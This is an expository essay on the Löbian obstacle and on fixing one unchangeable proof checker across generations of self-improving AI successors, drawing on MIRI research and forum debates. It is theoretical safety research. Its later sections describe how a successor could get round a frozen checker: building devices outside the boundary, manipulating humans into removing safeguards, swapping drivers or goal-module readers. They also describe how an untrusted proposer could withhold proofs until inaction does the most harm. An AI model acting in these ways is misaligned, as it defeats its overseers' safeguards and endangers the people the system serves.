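# Relying on one unchangeable proof checker across generations of AI successors

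## Successors, proofs and Löb's theorem

An AI system that writes software can also write AI systems. It may build a new system or change its own code. Either way, the result is its successor, and each such step is one generation. One proposal for keeping a long chain of successors safe is to attach the same proof checker to every generation. The checker is a program that must accept a mathematical proof that an action is safe before the system can take it. Most of the system may change from one generation to the next, but no generation may alter the checker, the logic of the proofs or the formal definition of "safe".

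Much of the theory behind this proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a paper on reliable reasoning in self-improving agents, argues that such agents may come to far surpass human intelligence, so a good deal depends on how the first agent reasons about its later versions. That reasoning has to be general, because a parent (the system that builds the successor) would gain little from building a successor if it could already work out every action the successor would take. The parent therefore needs grounds for approving actions that it cannot foresee.

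Some formal models of intelligence avoid this problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, assumes that its future versions will choose the best actions. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) drop that assumption in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Following Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, they treat an agent's future versions as part of its environment, so the agent has to establish that those versions will behave well. Installing new code is then an action like moving a robot's arm, and the same test applies to both.

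### The proposer and the checker

The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe has two main parts, a proposer and a checker (the MIRI papers call them the "suggester" and "verifier"). The proposer is an intelligent component that nobody fully trusts. It receives an observation and returns either an error or an action with a proof. The checker is a program that tests whether the proof follows the rules. If the proof passes, the agent takes the action. If the proof fails or the proposer returns an error, the agent takes a fallback action that its designers chose beforehand, which can simply be to do nothing.

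A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is a much stronger theory. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so the checker can be far simpler than the proposer.

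The specification, S, formally states what an action must satisfy to count as safe, and S(b) means that action b satisfies it. In Fallenstein and Soares's agent, S requires the action's expected utility to be at least that of the fallback action. The gate is the rule that the agent carries out an action b only if the checker accepts a proof of S(b).

A very small example shows how these parts fit together. Imagine a machine with two registers, both at 0, and the goal of setting them to two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. "Safe" here means no more than "reaches the goal". The proposer offers the action "write 2 in one register and 6 in the other", with a proof that runs roughly as follows:

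1. After the action, the registers hold 2 and 6 (from the axioms that describe the machine).
2. 2 + 6 = 8.
3. 2 × 6 = 12.
4. So after the action the registers hold numbers with sum 8 and product 12.

In a real formal proof each sum would take several lines, but the checker's job is the same. It confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and that the last line is the sentence the specification requires. If so, the machine writes the numbers. It makes no difference whether the proposer found 2 and 6 by solving x² − 8x + 12 = 0 or by trying pairs at random. A faulty or hostile proposer could offer 3 and 5, but 3 × 5 is 15, so unless T is contradictory, any attempted proof that the product is 12 must break a rule. The checker rejects it and the registers stay at 0.

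An outside observer can give a short argument for this design. The agent either takes the fallback action or takes one that T proves is at least as good. So if T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the agent never does worse than its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that our confidence in the agent therefore rests on our confidence in T. They would like the agent to use the same argument about a successor of the same design, but Löb's theorem prevents this.

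### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns what a theory T can prove about its own proofs. Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols, and a fixed code can turn every string into a number, so a theory about numbers also contains sentences about proofs. The sentence □A means "some number codes a proof of A in T". It is about whether a proof exists, even when A itself is about registers or robots. Anyone who thinks T is sound will accept that if □A holds, then A holds. The question is whether T can prove that implication.

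In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, settled the matter with a more general result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains it, everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true of the numbers, and yet Peano arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A" only in the trivial case where it already proves A. In symbols, with T ⊢ A for "T proves A":

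If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

The result holds for Peano arithmetic and for stronger theories such as ZFC. Its proof needs three facts about provability, the Löb conditions:

- If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. Whatever T proves, T also proves to be provable.
- T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). T proves that provable sentences can be combined in the ordinary way.
- T ⊢ □A → □□A. T proves that if something is provable, its provability is provable too.

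The proof of Löb's theorem also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which lets us construct self-referential sentences. For any sentence A, the lemma gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable in T, then A".

Assume that T proves "if A is provable, then A". Now suppose that L is provable. Then the equivalent sentence "if L is provable, then A" is also provable. T also proves that L is provable, and together these give a proof of A. By the assumption, A follows. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if L is provable, then A". Since that sentence is equivalent to L, T proves L. T therefore also proves that L is provable, and from this it proves A.

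The same steps in symbols:

1. T ⊢ □A → A (the assumption)
2. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A) (diagonal lemma)
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → A) (from 2, by the first and second conditions)
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □A) (from 3, by the second condition)
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L (third condition)
6. T ⊢ □L → □A (from 4 and 5)
7. T ⊢ □L → A (from 6 and 1)
8. T ⊢ L (from 7 and 2)
9. T ⊢ □L (from 8, by the first condition)
10. T ⊢ A (from 7 and 9)

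The proof first uses the assumption at line 7. By line 6, T has proved only that if L is provable, then so is A, which is harmless. The problem arises because the assumption lets T go from "A is provable" to A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which A is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means "if T proves a contradiction, then a contradiction is true". Since no contradiction is true, this amounts to saying that T proves no contradiction, which is what it means for T to be consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves that sentence, T proves ⊥. So a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

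The soundness schema for T consists of the sentences □A → A, one for every sentence A. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove all of them, because one of them states that T is consistent. Löb's theorem shows more generally that T proves □A → A only if it also proves A. This limit therefore applies to ordinary claims about registers and actions as well as to the self-referential sentences that logicians build.

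### Where the parent's argument breaks

Suppose the parent considers building a successor with the same gate and the same theory T. Under the unified criterion, as it can be called, building a successor is an action like any other, and the parent must prove from its consequences that it is safe. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the parent must prove that the action installs the successor and that the successor's fallback action is at least as good as the parent's own. Fallenstein and Soares assume both of these claims about the environment. The parent must still prove that whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the successor's fallback.

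Part of this is easy. The parent can inspect the successor's code and see that it acts only on proofs. Leaving the fallback case aside, T proves:

for every action b, if the successor does b, then □S(b).

What the parent needs is:

for every action b, if the successor does b, then S(b).

The two sentences differ by one box. To remove it, T would have to prove □S(b) → S(b) for actions the parent has not seen, which is the soundness schema restricted to sentences about safety. The restriction does not help because, by Löb's theorem, T can prove □S(b) → S(b) for a given action b only if it already proves S(b).

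If T could prove the link for all actions at once, and so approve its own future proofs in general, it would approve every action, safe or not. Let A be the sentence "every action is safe". If A is provable, then S(b) is provable for each action b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this step among those Peano arithmetic can itself prove. By the link, S(b) then holds for each b, so A holds. T therefore proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem T proves A. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the parent would prove that the successor's fallback is the worst possible policy, since every action would count as at least as good.

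A consistent theory cannot prove its own soundness schema, so a system cannot approve a successor's reasoning in advance if the successor uses the same theory. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle arises even in the register example, where the arithmetic is trivial. Suppose the machine hands the job to a successor with a faster proposer and the same gate. T proves that the successor will write only pairs of numbers that T proves to have sum 8 and product 12. To conclude that the registers will end up right, T must rule out wrong pairs, such as 3 and 5. T proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, but it would also have to prove that no proof in T ends with "3 × 5 = 12". Such a proof would make T inconsistent, so ruling it out amounts to proving that T is consistent, which T cannot do if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

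A successor that added and multiplied the two numbers for itself before writing them would avoid this problem, because T can prove directly that such a program writes only correct pairs. Proofs are used because claims about what an action will do in the world over many years generally can't be tested directly, as the toy goal can.

Logicians can construct a theory T whose axioms include the missing principle that whatever T proves is true, but by the argument above such a theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares describe what would go wrong in practice, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will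 get pressed anyway. If proofs are always right, the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button. An agent that uses ZFC, with no such axiom, cannot justify waiting and presses the button at once. The obstacle that stops an agent from approving good successors also stops this bad reasoning, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

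They find the same obstacle in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of a proposed new version that uses the same theory. Leaving the code alone does not avoid the problem, because they count that as a rewrite into an identical machine. An inconsistent machine could approve any action if its proposer happened to find a proof that used the inconsistency, and that action might by luck be the best one. The machine cannot rule out that its unchanged self would do this, so it cannot prove that any alternative is strictly better than carrying on as before.

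How much this matters for real systems depends on whether they would use formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares grant that reasoning about the physical world through formal logic is unrealistic. They defend the model by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it wherever it needed very high confidence in a property of its successor. They also point to a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the obstacle, but runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. This is some evidence that the difficulty extends beyond formal logic, though it comes from only one alternative system.

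### Per-action checking and wholesale trust

Löb's theorem does not interfere with using a proof that has already been supplied. If the proposer gives a proof in T that 2 and 6 meet the goal, anyone who reasons in T can follow its steps to the conclusion. They don't have to infer the conclusion from the fact that a proof exists, so they don't need a principle that provable sentences are true.

The difference has an exact form. Write Proof(p, A) for "the number p codes a proof of A in T". For each particular number p, T proves

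Proof(p, A) → A.

For each particular number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A". If p does code a proof of A, then T proves A, and the implication follows. If p does not, T can prove that by a finite computation, and the implication follows because its first half is false. But unless T already proves A, it cannot prove the general sentence that covers all values of p at once, "if any number codes a proof of A, then A", which is the same as □A → A.

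Per-action checking means accepting each action only after checking its own proof, so it relies on the single cases. Wholesale trust requires the generalisation, because it means accepting in advance that whatever a reasoner or checker will approve is correct. An agent at its gate checks each action as it comes up, and its successor will do the same. The parent needs wholesale trust only because the unified criterion requires it to vouch for all the successor's later actions when it builds the successor, before any of their proofs exist. It could get that trust by giving the successor a weaker theory than its own, but the theories would then grow weaker with each generation. Alternatively, it could use a split criterion, which requires only that a change to the system preserve the gate.

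## How a frozen checker avoids the Löbian obstacle, and what it gives up

The unified criterion requires the parent to justify everything its successor will ever do, and Löb's theorem shows that it can't. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, written for MIRI, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) describe a less demanding criterion that applies one test to a system's actions on the world and another to its changes to itself. They present it to show how easily separating the tests removes the obstacle, but they argue against relying on this criterion.

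### The two criteria

In a simple version of the problem there is a goal, G, and a safe action is one that brings G about. Write do(b) for "the system carries out b". Under the unified criterion, the system may carry out an action b only if

T ⊢ do(b) → G.

If b installs a successor, the proof has to cover the successor's later actions as well.

The split criterion, from section 5.3 of the paper, sorts actions into outward ones, which act on the environment, and inward ones, which change the system itself. In slightly altered notation, it defines a condition C:

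C(b) ↔ [b is outward → (do(b) → G)] ∧ [b is inward → (do(b) → for every c, (do(c) → □C(c)))]

Here c ranges over the actions open to the system after b changes it. The system may carry out b only if T ⊢ C(b).

For an outward action, the inward clause holds trivially, so C(b) reduces to do(b) → G, the old test limited to actions on the environment.

For an inward action, the outward clause holds trivially, and the rest of the definition doesn't mention G. It requires that the changed system take no action c unless T proves C(c). If c is outward, the proof must show that c reaches the goal. If c is another inward change, the proof must show that the next version follows the same rule. C therefore appears in its own definition, which is legitimate because the diagonal lemma supplies self-referential formulas, as it did with the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem.

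### Why Löb's theorem has nothing to block

Suppose the register machine considers an inward change b that installs a faster proposer and leaves the gate alone. Leaving the fallback action aside, T can prove C(b) from the machine's code:

1. After b, the machine carries out an action c only if the checker accepts some p as a proof of C(c).
2. If the checker accepts p as a proof of C(c), then p is a proof of C(c) in T.
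3. So after b, for every action c, if the machine carries out c, then □C(c).

The proof can stop at line 3 because that line is what the inward clause requires. Lines 1 and 2 describe how pieces of code behave, and T can prove such statements without assuming that its own theorems are true. Under the unified criterion, the machine would also have to infer C(c) from □C(c), and then the goal from C(c). Löb's theorem rules out the first inference as a general principle, but the split criterion doesn't require it.

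The gate checks the new proposer's later suggestions one action at a time, which Löb's theorem does not block. The new version can approve its own successor by the same three-line argument, and so can the millionth version. None of them has to conclude that the whole chain is safe. An outside observer who thinks T is sound can conclude this, so the people who built the first system, rather than its successors, hold the belief that the gate is sound.

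It matters that outward actions keep a test of their own. Suppose we tried to relax the unified criterion for all actions at once, with a condition D that an action meets if it is safe or if T proves that it meets D:

D(b) ↔ S(b) ∨ □D(b)

T can prove D(b) without proving that b is safe. The definition gives □D(b) → D(b), so by Löb's theorem T proves D(b) for every action b, including writing 3 and 5. D(b) behaves like the sentences Henkin asked about, which are equivalent to their own provability. The split criterion avoids this because C(b) contains no box when b is an outward action.

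Inward actions can still form a loop, though a fairly harmless one. Suppose a system plans only to rewrite itself once a second forever. Let A be the sentence "every rewrite in this series meets C". If A is provable, then each rewrite leads only to an action for which □C holds, and C requires nothing more of a rewrite. So T proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem T proves A. The criterion therefore allows the system to keep rewriting itself forever without ever acting outwardly. It also allows a system to switch itself off, since a system that takes no further actions takes no unproved ones. The split criterion prevents unproved outward actions, but it doesn't guarantee that any system ever pursues the goal.

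### Three principles that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want a self-modifying system to satisfy three principles, and the obstacle arises from the combination.

The Vingean principle, named after Vernor Vinge, is that a parent shouldn't have to know exactly what its successor will do. In formal terms, the parent may refer to the successor's actions only in general sentences that begin "for every action c". It may inspect the successor's code and prove that the motors run only after the checker has accepted a proof, but it may not simulate the successor to see which action it takes.

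The tiling principle is that a system should be able to approve successors much like itself. It is named after the repeating pattern of floor tiles. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the online announcement of the 2013 paper, says that this similarity includes the successors' goals.

According to the naturalistic principle, a system should treat itself as part of the world. The matter inside its casing obeys the same physics as the matter outside, so the same rules should govern how the system acts on both.

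Giving up any one of these principles removes the obstacle. Without the Vingean principle, the parent can work out that its successor will write 2 and 6 and check the sums directly, but it then has to do the successor's job itself. Without the tiling principle, the parent can give its successor a weaker theory. A theory that consists of T and the axiom "T is sound" can approve a successor that uses plain T, and a stack of ten such axioms lasts for ten generations. An infinite stack doesn't help, because each successor must have a lower place in the ordering of theories than its parent, and every descending sequence of this kind is finite.

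A frozen checker gives up the naturalistic principle and keeps the other two. The parent needn't predict its successor, and the successor can use the same theory and pursue the same goal. But the designers must draw a boundary around the system and specify what falls on each side. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that this boundary is hard to draw and may not be safe.

### Processors, helpers and goal modules

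Suppose the system plans to buy a new processor. The purchase takes place in the environment, so the outward clause applies and the system must prove that the purchase reaches the goal. But a processor helps only through the actions the system later takes with it, so the system faces the Löbian obstacle again. If the designers class the purchase as inward, the system must instead prove that the gate will survive the delivery and installation of a device it does not yet have.

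The designers could split the purchase into two steps, treating delivery as an outward action and connection as an inward one. They could also loosen the specification to require only that outward actions do no harm. The system could then prove that a processor in a box is harmless, and later prove that connecting it leaves the gate intact. This seems workable for a processor, but it requires judging the delivery without considering what it makes possible. Such a specification will also allow a delivery of dangerous parts as long as they stay in the box.

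A separate agent in the environment is a harder case. Suppose the system is considering building a robot with the same gate, checker and theory as its own. If it installed the same software on its own hardware, the inward clause would apply and the three-line proof would work. But the robot is outside the boundary, so the system has to prove that building it will achieve the goal, and Löb's theorem blocks the general argument for that.

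The designers might respond by extending the inward clause to every agent the system builds, but they would then need a formal definition of an agent that covers robots and hired programmers and perhaps leaves out thermostats. Any gap in the definition is a way around the freeze, because a system that may not change its own checker could build a device outside the boundary to change it. Under the split criterion, the system would still have to prove that building the device reaches G, but that may be easy if G concerns only the contents of two registers and not the device's other effects. The system could also get people to make the change. In *Understanding Trust*, a later study of tiling for agents that maximise expected utility, Demski argues that designers must ensure that an AI has no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by direct self-modification or by manipulating humans. A rule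 about inward changes covers only direct self-modification.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider a goal module that no version of the system may alter. The module might take a description of an outcome and return a number, and the rest of the system would seek outcomes with high numbers. A later version could leave the module untouched but rewrite the code that reads the number, so that the system seeks low numbers instead. It could also change the format of the descriptions, so that the module scores outcomes that have little to do with what will happen. Either change would give the system a different goal without altering the module. To protect the goal, the designers also have to fix the meaning of the module's input and output, which restricts every piece of code that handles them.

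A frozen checker accepts a proof about an action under a certain name, and other code turns that name into a physical event. If a successor of the register machine installs a new driver that writes a 9 whenever it receives a 6, the proposer can offer "write 2 and 6" and the checker can correctly accept the proof, but the registers will end up holding 2 and 9. The axioms that describe the machine are no longer accurate.

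The split criterion, properly applied, would have stopped the new driver, though a simple ban on editing the checker's code would not have. The criterion's inward clause covers the actions that the changed system actually carries out, so the parent would have had to prove that the driver carries out the actions as named. So the designers can freeze the drivers, the sensors and anything else that links the symbols to the world, along with the checker, but then successors can't improve the hardware interface at all. Alternatively, they can require every change to these parts to come with a proof that the links still hold. This allows improvements, but the theory has to contain a good description of the hardware, which is much more to get right than a list of logical rules.

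### An argument over proof-gated rewriting

Commenters on *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a post on the forum LessWrong that presented MIRI's work as a source of easily overlooked theoretical progress, argued at length about whether the obstacle matters. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, thought a much simpler approach would do. His main opponent was Fallenstein, who later wrote the 2014 paper with Soares.

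Steinhardt imagined a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and calculates a utility, a number that measures how well things are going. The program may replace its action-choosing routine if it can prove that, from some point on, the new routine will always give higher utility than the old one would have. He suspected that no method could settle this for every possible routine, but the program can choose routines that are easy to reason about. For instance, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many regions and list every move between regions that the new routine might cause, even if the list includes some that it never would. This gives a finite diagram that existing tools can check completely. More generally, Steinhardt suggested, the program could accept only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Some safe rewrites have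 no such proof, but he didn't think losing them would matter much.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started from this rule, and that the difficulty was unrelated to safe rewrites that lack proofs. Steinhardt expected the rule to keep the program safe, presumably because he believed that a rewrite with a proof of safety is in fact safe. The program can't use that reasoning about a successor that follows the same rule. Steinhardt agreed that a program can't approve a rewrite just because its later self will act only on proofs. He considered that strategy naive, and thought the remedy was to use proofs that establish something substantive about the new code.

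Fallenstein doubted that such work could extend along a chain of successors. The millionth AI would use design principles that neither the human designers nor the first AI could understand. Nobody at the start could examine its code, so confidence in it would have to come from a general argument that each safe system builds only safe systems. The verification tools Steinhardt had in mind can show that a particular loop ends because a counter goes down at every pass, but Fallenstein didn't see how they could show that a program will reason correctly about the programs it writes.

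Steinhardt answered that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, and that human reasoning didn't seem to run into the obstacle. He asked for concrete examples, and said that all the ones he knew from his and his colleagues' work pointed the other way. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, saying that nobody could yet write down a real self-improving AI of the relevant kind. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning escapes the obstacle, but doubted that such reasoning could give enough confidence for a system that makes billions of changes to itself. Another commenter objected that a system needn't use proofs about its successors, and pointed to GOLEM, a design that tests proposed successors in simulation. GOLEM gives up part of the Vingean principle, because the parent learns what a successor does by watching it. Its tests also cover only the situations that the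 parent thinks to simulate.

Much of the disagreement depends on what a proof that a rewrite is safe has to establish. Steinhardt's condition compares the utilities that follow from the old and new routines, so it judges a rewrite by its consequences, as the unified criterion does. His finite diagrams work because they let the parent foresee the successor's behaviour in outline. Fallenstein seems to have been right that they would not work for a successor that keeps inventing new kinds of successor. But if "safe" meant only "keeps the gate", Steinhardt's general rule would be the inward clause of the split criterion. Löb's theorem would not affect it, and the first AI would not have to prove anything about the millionth. The rule would stay simple, but it would have the boundary problems described above.

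Another commenter's thought experiment came close to this version. A robot arm in a box bakes cakes, and the box also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a real chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the system edit its own code, including the module, if the module approves. A second commenter thought this system would be safe but unable to improve itself usefully, because its designers hadn't built the module with self-modification in mind. The commenter who proposed the experiment then asked whether the module would really stop the system from replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one.

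Whether the module can approve an edit depends on what it must establish. If it must predict that the puppy will survive everything the edited system does, it has to trust its own future vetoes, so even a new sorting routine raises the Löbian obstacle. If it only has to establish that the edit leaves the module in place and in control, the new routine passes easily.

### Successors that cannot improve their logic

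A reader of the 2013 paper proposed a rule much like the split criterion. Under this rule, a system acts only when it finds a proof in T that the action is safe, and it builds no system that lacks these restrictions. The reader noticed that this would stop the whole series from improving its basic logic, and asked whether the drawback was too severe.

A toy model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, another forum post, shows where the drawback comes from. Someone either offers a program X chocolate or shows it the source code of a program Y and asks whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. The post assumes that X can find out whether Peano arithmetic proves any given sentence.

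A program can win by saying yes to chocolate and refusing all successors, but this leaves no second generation. It can also win by accepting only exact copies of itself. This is the most extreme form of freezing, and it rules out a successor that differs by a single comment in the code. Under the unified criterion, the program accepts a successor Y whenever Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner, but a program that uses this criterion can't accept even its own copy.

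A looser rule fails in the opposite direction. Suppose X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate, and so is a loser. If the sentence is provable, X accepts Y, so X is not a winner, and the sentence is true because its condition is false. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves the sentence itself, so X accepts Y. The same reasoning makes X accept every loser.

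Wei, a correspondent of the post's author, suggested a rule that works. X says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only programs X would accept. The first condition corresponds to the outward clause and the second to the inward clause. X accepts its own copy, since the copy obviously accepts nothing that X would refuse. If Peano arithmetic is sound, X is a winner, because every program it accepts says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would also accept, so the same holds for every later successor in the chain.

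Under Wei's rule, the set of acceptable successors can shrink from one generation to the next but can never grow. A successor that relied on ZFC could accept programs whose good behaviour ZFC proves and Peano arithmetic doesn't. X would have refused those programs, so it must refuse the successor too. The post's preferred rule counts the steps before a program can lose, where refusing chocolate is a loss in one step and accepting a program that refuses chocolate is a loss in two. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. This rule also lets X accept its own copy, and the post describes a program that it accepts and Wei's rule rejects. The ban on growth is therefore stricter than it has to be, though X still relies on Peano arithmetic for every approval.

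Even with a frozen theory T, the proposer can use ZFC, experiments or guesswork to find an action, as long as it then produces a proof in T that the action is safe. But the gate also rejects safe actions if T can't prove they are safe. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic and the specification is that a certain bell must never ring. The proposer wants to start a machine that searches for ever through the proofs of Peano arithmetic and rings the bell if it finds a contradiction. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so a proposer using ZFC can work out that the bell will stay silent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove this if it is consistent. The gate therefore rejects the action, and will do so in every later generation, however good the proposers become.

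## What remains unproved when every action is checked

The gate in the bell example rejects a safe action because T can't prove that it is safe. A gate can also make the opposite mistake and accept an unsafe action, even when the checker is frozen and no generation can act without a proof. Concluding that every action is safe because every action was checked relies on premises that the checker doesn't test.

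### The six premises

The argument needs all of these claims:

- The checker's code works. If it accepts a text as a proof of A in T, the text really is a proof of A in T.
- The logic and mathematics in T are sound.
- The axioms in T about the world are true.
- The specification matches what the designers meant by "safe".
- Every action passes through the gate, except the fallback action.
- The fallback action, which may be to do nothing, is harmless.

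Every action the system takes is either the fallback action, which is harmless, or an action b whose proof the checker accepted, since all actions except the fallback pass through the gate. Because the code works, T proves S(b). Because T's mathematics is sound and its axioms about the world are true, S(b) is true. Because the specification matches what the designers meant, b is safe.

A false axiom makes a theory unsound whether it is about motors or numbers. The list separates the two kinds of axiom because people have very different grounds for believing them, and mathematicians can vouch only for the ones about numbers.

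The conclusion can fail if even one of the six premises is false. The machine that must set two registers to numbers with sum 8 and product 12 can illustrate most of these cases.

Checking every action does not prove that the checker's own code is correct. Suppose the checker confirms sums and products with four-bit arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by 16. The proposer offers 10 and 14. Their sum is 24 and their product is 140, but the checker computes 8 and 12. It therefore accepts an invalid proof that the numbers add to 8 and multiply to 12, and the registers end up holding 10 and 14.

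Checking every action does not prove that the axioms of T are true. Suppose someone adds the axiom that if a × c = b × c, then a = b, and forgets the case where c is 0. Since 15 × 0 = 12 × 0, T now proves that 15 = 12, and so that 3 × 5 = 12. A checker with no bugs will then accept 3 and 5 as factors of 12.

That version of T is inconsistent, so a search for contradictions might expose the mistake. But a consistent theory can still prove false statements. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. Suppose the proposer wants to run a heater until a computer finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and the specification requires that the heater eventually switch off. The enlarged theory proves that it will, so the gate allows the action, but the heater never switches off.

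Checking a proof does not establish that its axioms about the world are true. Suppose T contains an axiom that each register can hold any number up to 15, but the second register has a fault and can't hold more than 5. The proof that 2 and 6 will work is valid, but the registers end up holding 2 and 5. Such an axiom may also be true when the designers write it and become false when a part wears out.

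**The specification.** Suppose the registers control a drug pump. The first holds the dose in milligrams and the second holds the hours between doses. The designers want 2 mg every 6 hours and specify a sum of 8 and a product of 12. The pair 6 and 2 also meets this specification, but it gives the patient 6 mg every 2 hours, or 72 mg a day instead of 8.

Suppose the proposer uses the registers as scratch space while it looks for a solution, and tries 3 and 5 there. The registers now hold the wrong numbers, although the proposer never submitted this change as an action to be checked. Any running computer changes its memory, draws power and gives off heat, so the designers have to decide which of these effects count as actions and make sure the rest can do no harm.

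If the proposer offers no valid proof, the system falls back to leaving the registers at 0. This is harmless on a workbench, but if the registers control the pump, the patient gets no drug. An untrusted proposer can trigger the fallback by withholding proofs, so even if it can't get a harmful action past the gate, it can wait until inaction would do the most damage. A bad fallback matters even more in Fallenstein and Soares's agent, because its specification requires only that an action be at least as good as the fallback.

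### Where the trust goes

The designers install the gate before any of the proofs exist, so they are in the same position as a parent under the unified criterion. Write Acc(A) for "the checker accepts some text as a proof of A". By inspecting the system, the designers can establish that for every action b other than the fallback,

if the system does b, then Acc(S(b)).

To conclude that the system will meet its specification, they also need

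Acc(S(b)) → S(b)

for every action b. This is the soundness schema for the checker, restricted to sentences about safety. To believe it, the designers have to believe that the code works, that T's mathematics is sound and that its axioms about the world are true, at least as far as these matter for proofs of safety.

T can't prove this schema for them. Suppose T proves that the checker accepts every correct proof, so that T ⊢ □A → Acc(A). If T also proved Acc(A) → A, it would prove □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it would prove A. So T can prove that the checker is right about a safety sentence only if T already proves that sentence.

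ZFC, a stronger theory than Peano arithmetic, proves that everything Peano arithmetic proves about the whole numbers is true. But designers who use that result rely on ZFC, and they would need a still stronger theory to prove that ZFC is sound. A stronger theory is of little use for the axioms about the world, because the evidence for them has to come from observation.

The designers therefore have to place wholesale trust in the frozen checker, in advance, instead of in the successors. Anyone else who relies on the system must also trust the checker, and must trust that the designers drew the boundary and wrote the specification correctly.

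An unchangeable checker spares the designers from having to trust the proposers, which may become far more intelligent than they are and reason in ways that nobody can follow. The designers only have to trust a short program, which they can study for years before they switch the system on. Once the system is running, though, its record adds little evidence that the checker is sound, because forty generations of accepted proofs would look much the same if the checker had a flaw that no proposer had yet used.

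### Does trust need a proof?

One critic of research on the Löbian obstacle argued that unproved trust of this kind is not a defect. A logic is a set of rules for handling symbols, and the rules alone don't determine whether its theorems are true, because that depends on what the symbols refer to. So any agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes, outside its logic, that what it proves is true. People do the same when they rely on arithmetic without first proving it consistent.

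The critic accepted Löb's theorem but denied that it creates an obstacle. The critic argued that an agent surely trusts its own reasoning, so a definition of trust that implies otherwise must be a bad one. On this view, an agent that assumes its own proofs can be trusted can assume the same of anyone else's proofs in the same logic, such as a successor's.

Another researcher replied that the critic had described the same agent as the 2013 paper. If the assumption stays outside the agent's reasoning and doesn't change what the agent does, the agent still can't approve its successor. Adding the assumption to T as an axiom either brings back theories that weaken with each generation or makes the theory inconsistent.

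Trusting a successor here means being willing to give it important work before its proofs exist. The researcher pointed out that the obstacle concerns only this kind of trust. The critic answered that ensuring a successor acts only on valid proofs is a separate problem. The researcher thought deciding whether to delegate was the whole problem.

The two did find a useful distinction between the principles an agent acts on and those it explicitly endorses. A chess program chooses its moves by the rules in its code, but it contains no claim that these are the correct rules of chess. Likewise, an agent can act on proofs in T without holding that T is sound.

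A system with a frozen checker works this way, so the critic's view fits it quite well, but only because the split criterion has changed the conditions under which the system may act. The researcher was right that an assumption that didn't affect those conditions would not have helped.

Checking every action gives the designers no reason to think that the assumptions they trust are correct. They can't avoid unproved assumptions altogether, since every proof of soundness relies on some theory that a doubter could question. But some assumptions are much better founded than others. Mathematicians have worked with Peano arithmetic for more than a century without finding a contradiction, while a new description of a robot's motors or a new definition of harm has no such record. If the description or definition is wrong, the checker will still accept proofs that rely on it.

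Another response is to stop asking for proofs. Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties across generations. Demski sketches some results of this kind using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. Such an agent doesn't need a proof that its successor is safe, but a good outcome still depends on its probabilities and utility function, much as it depends on the axioms and specification in a proof-based system.

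### A gate with zero error

Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that self-improving systems need gates that verify safety rather than predict it. Scrivens models a system as a list of numbers, its parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. At each step the system proposes new values for them, and a gate accepts or rejects the proposal.

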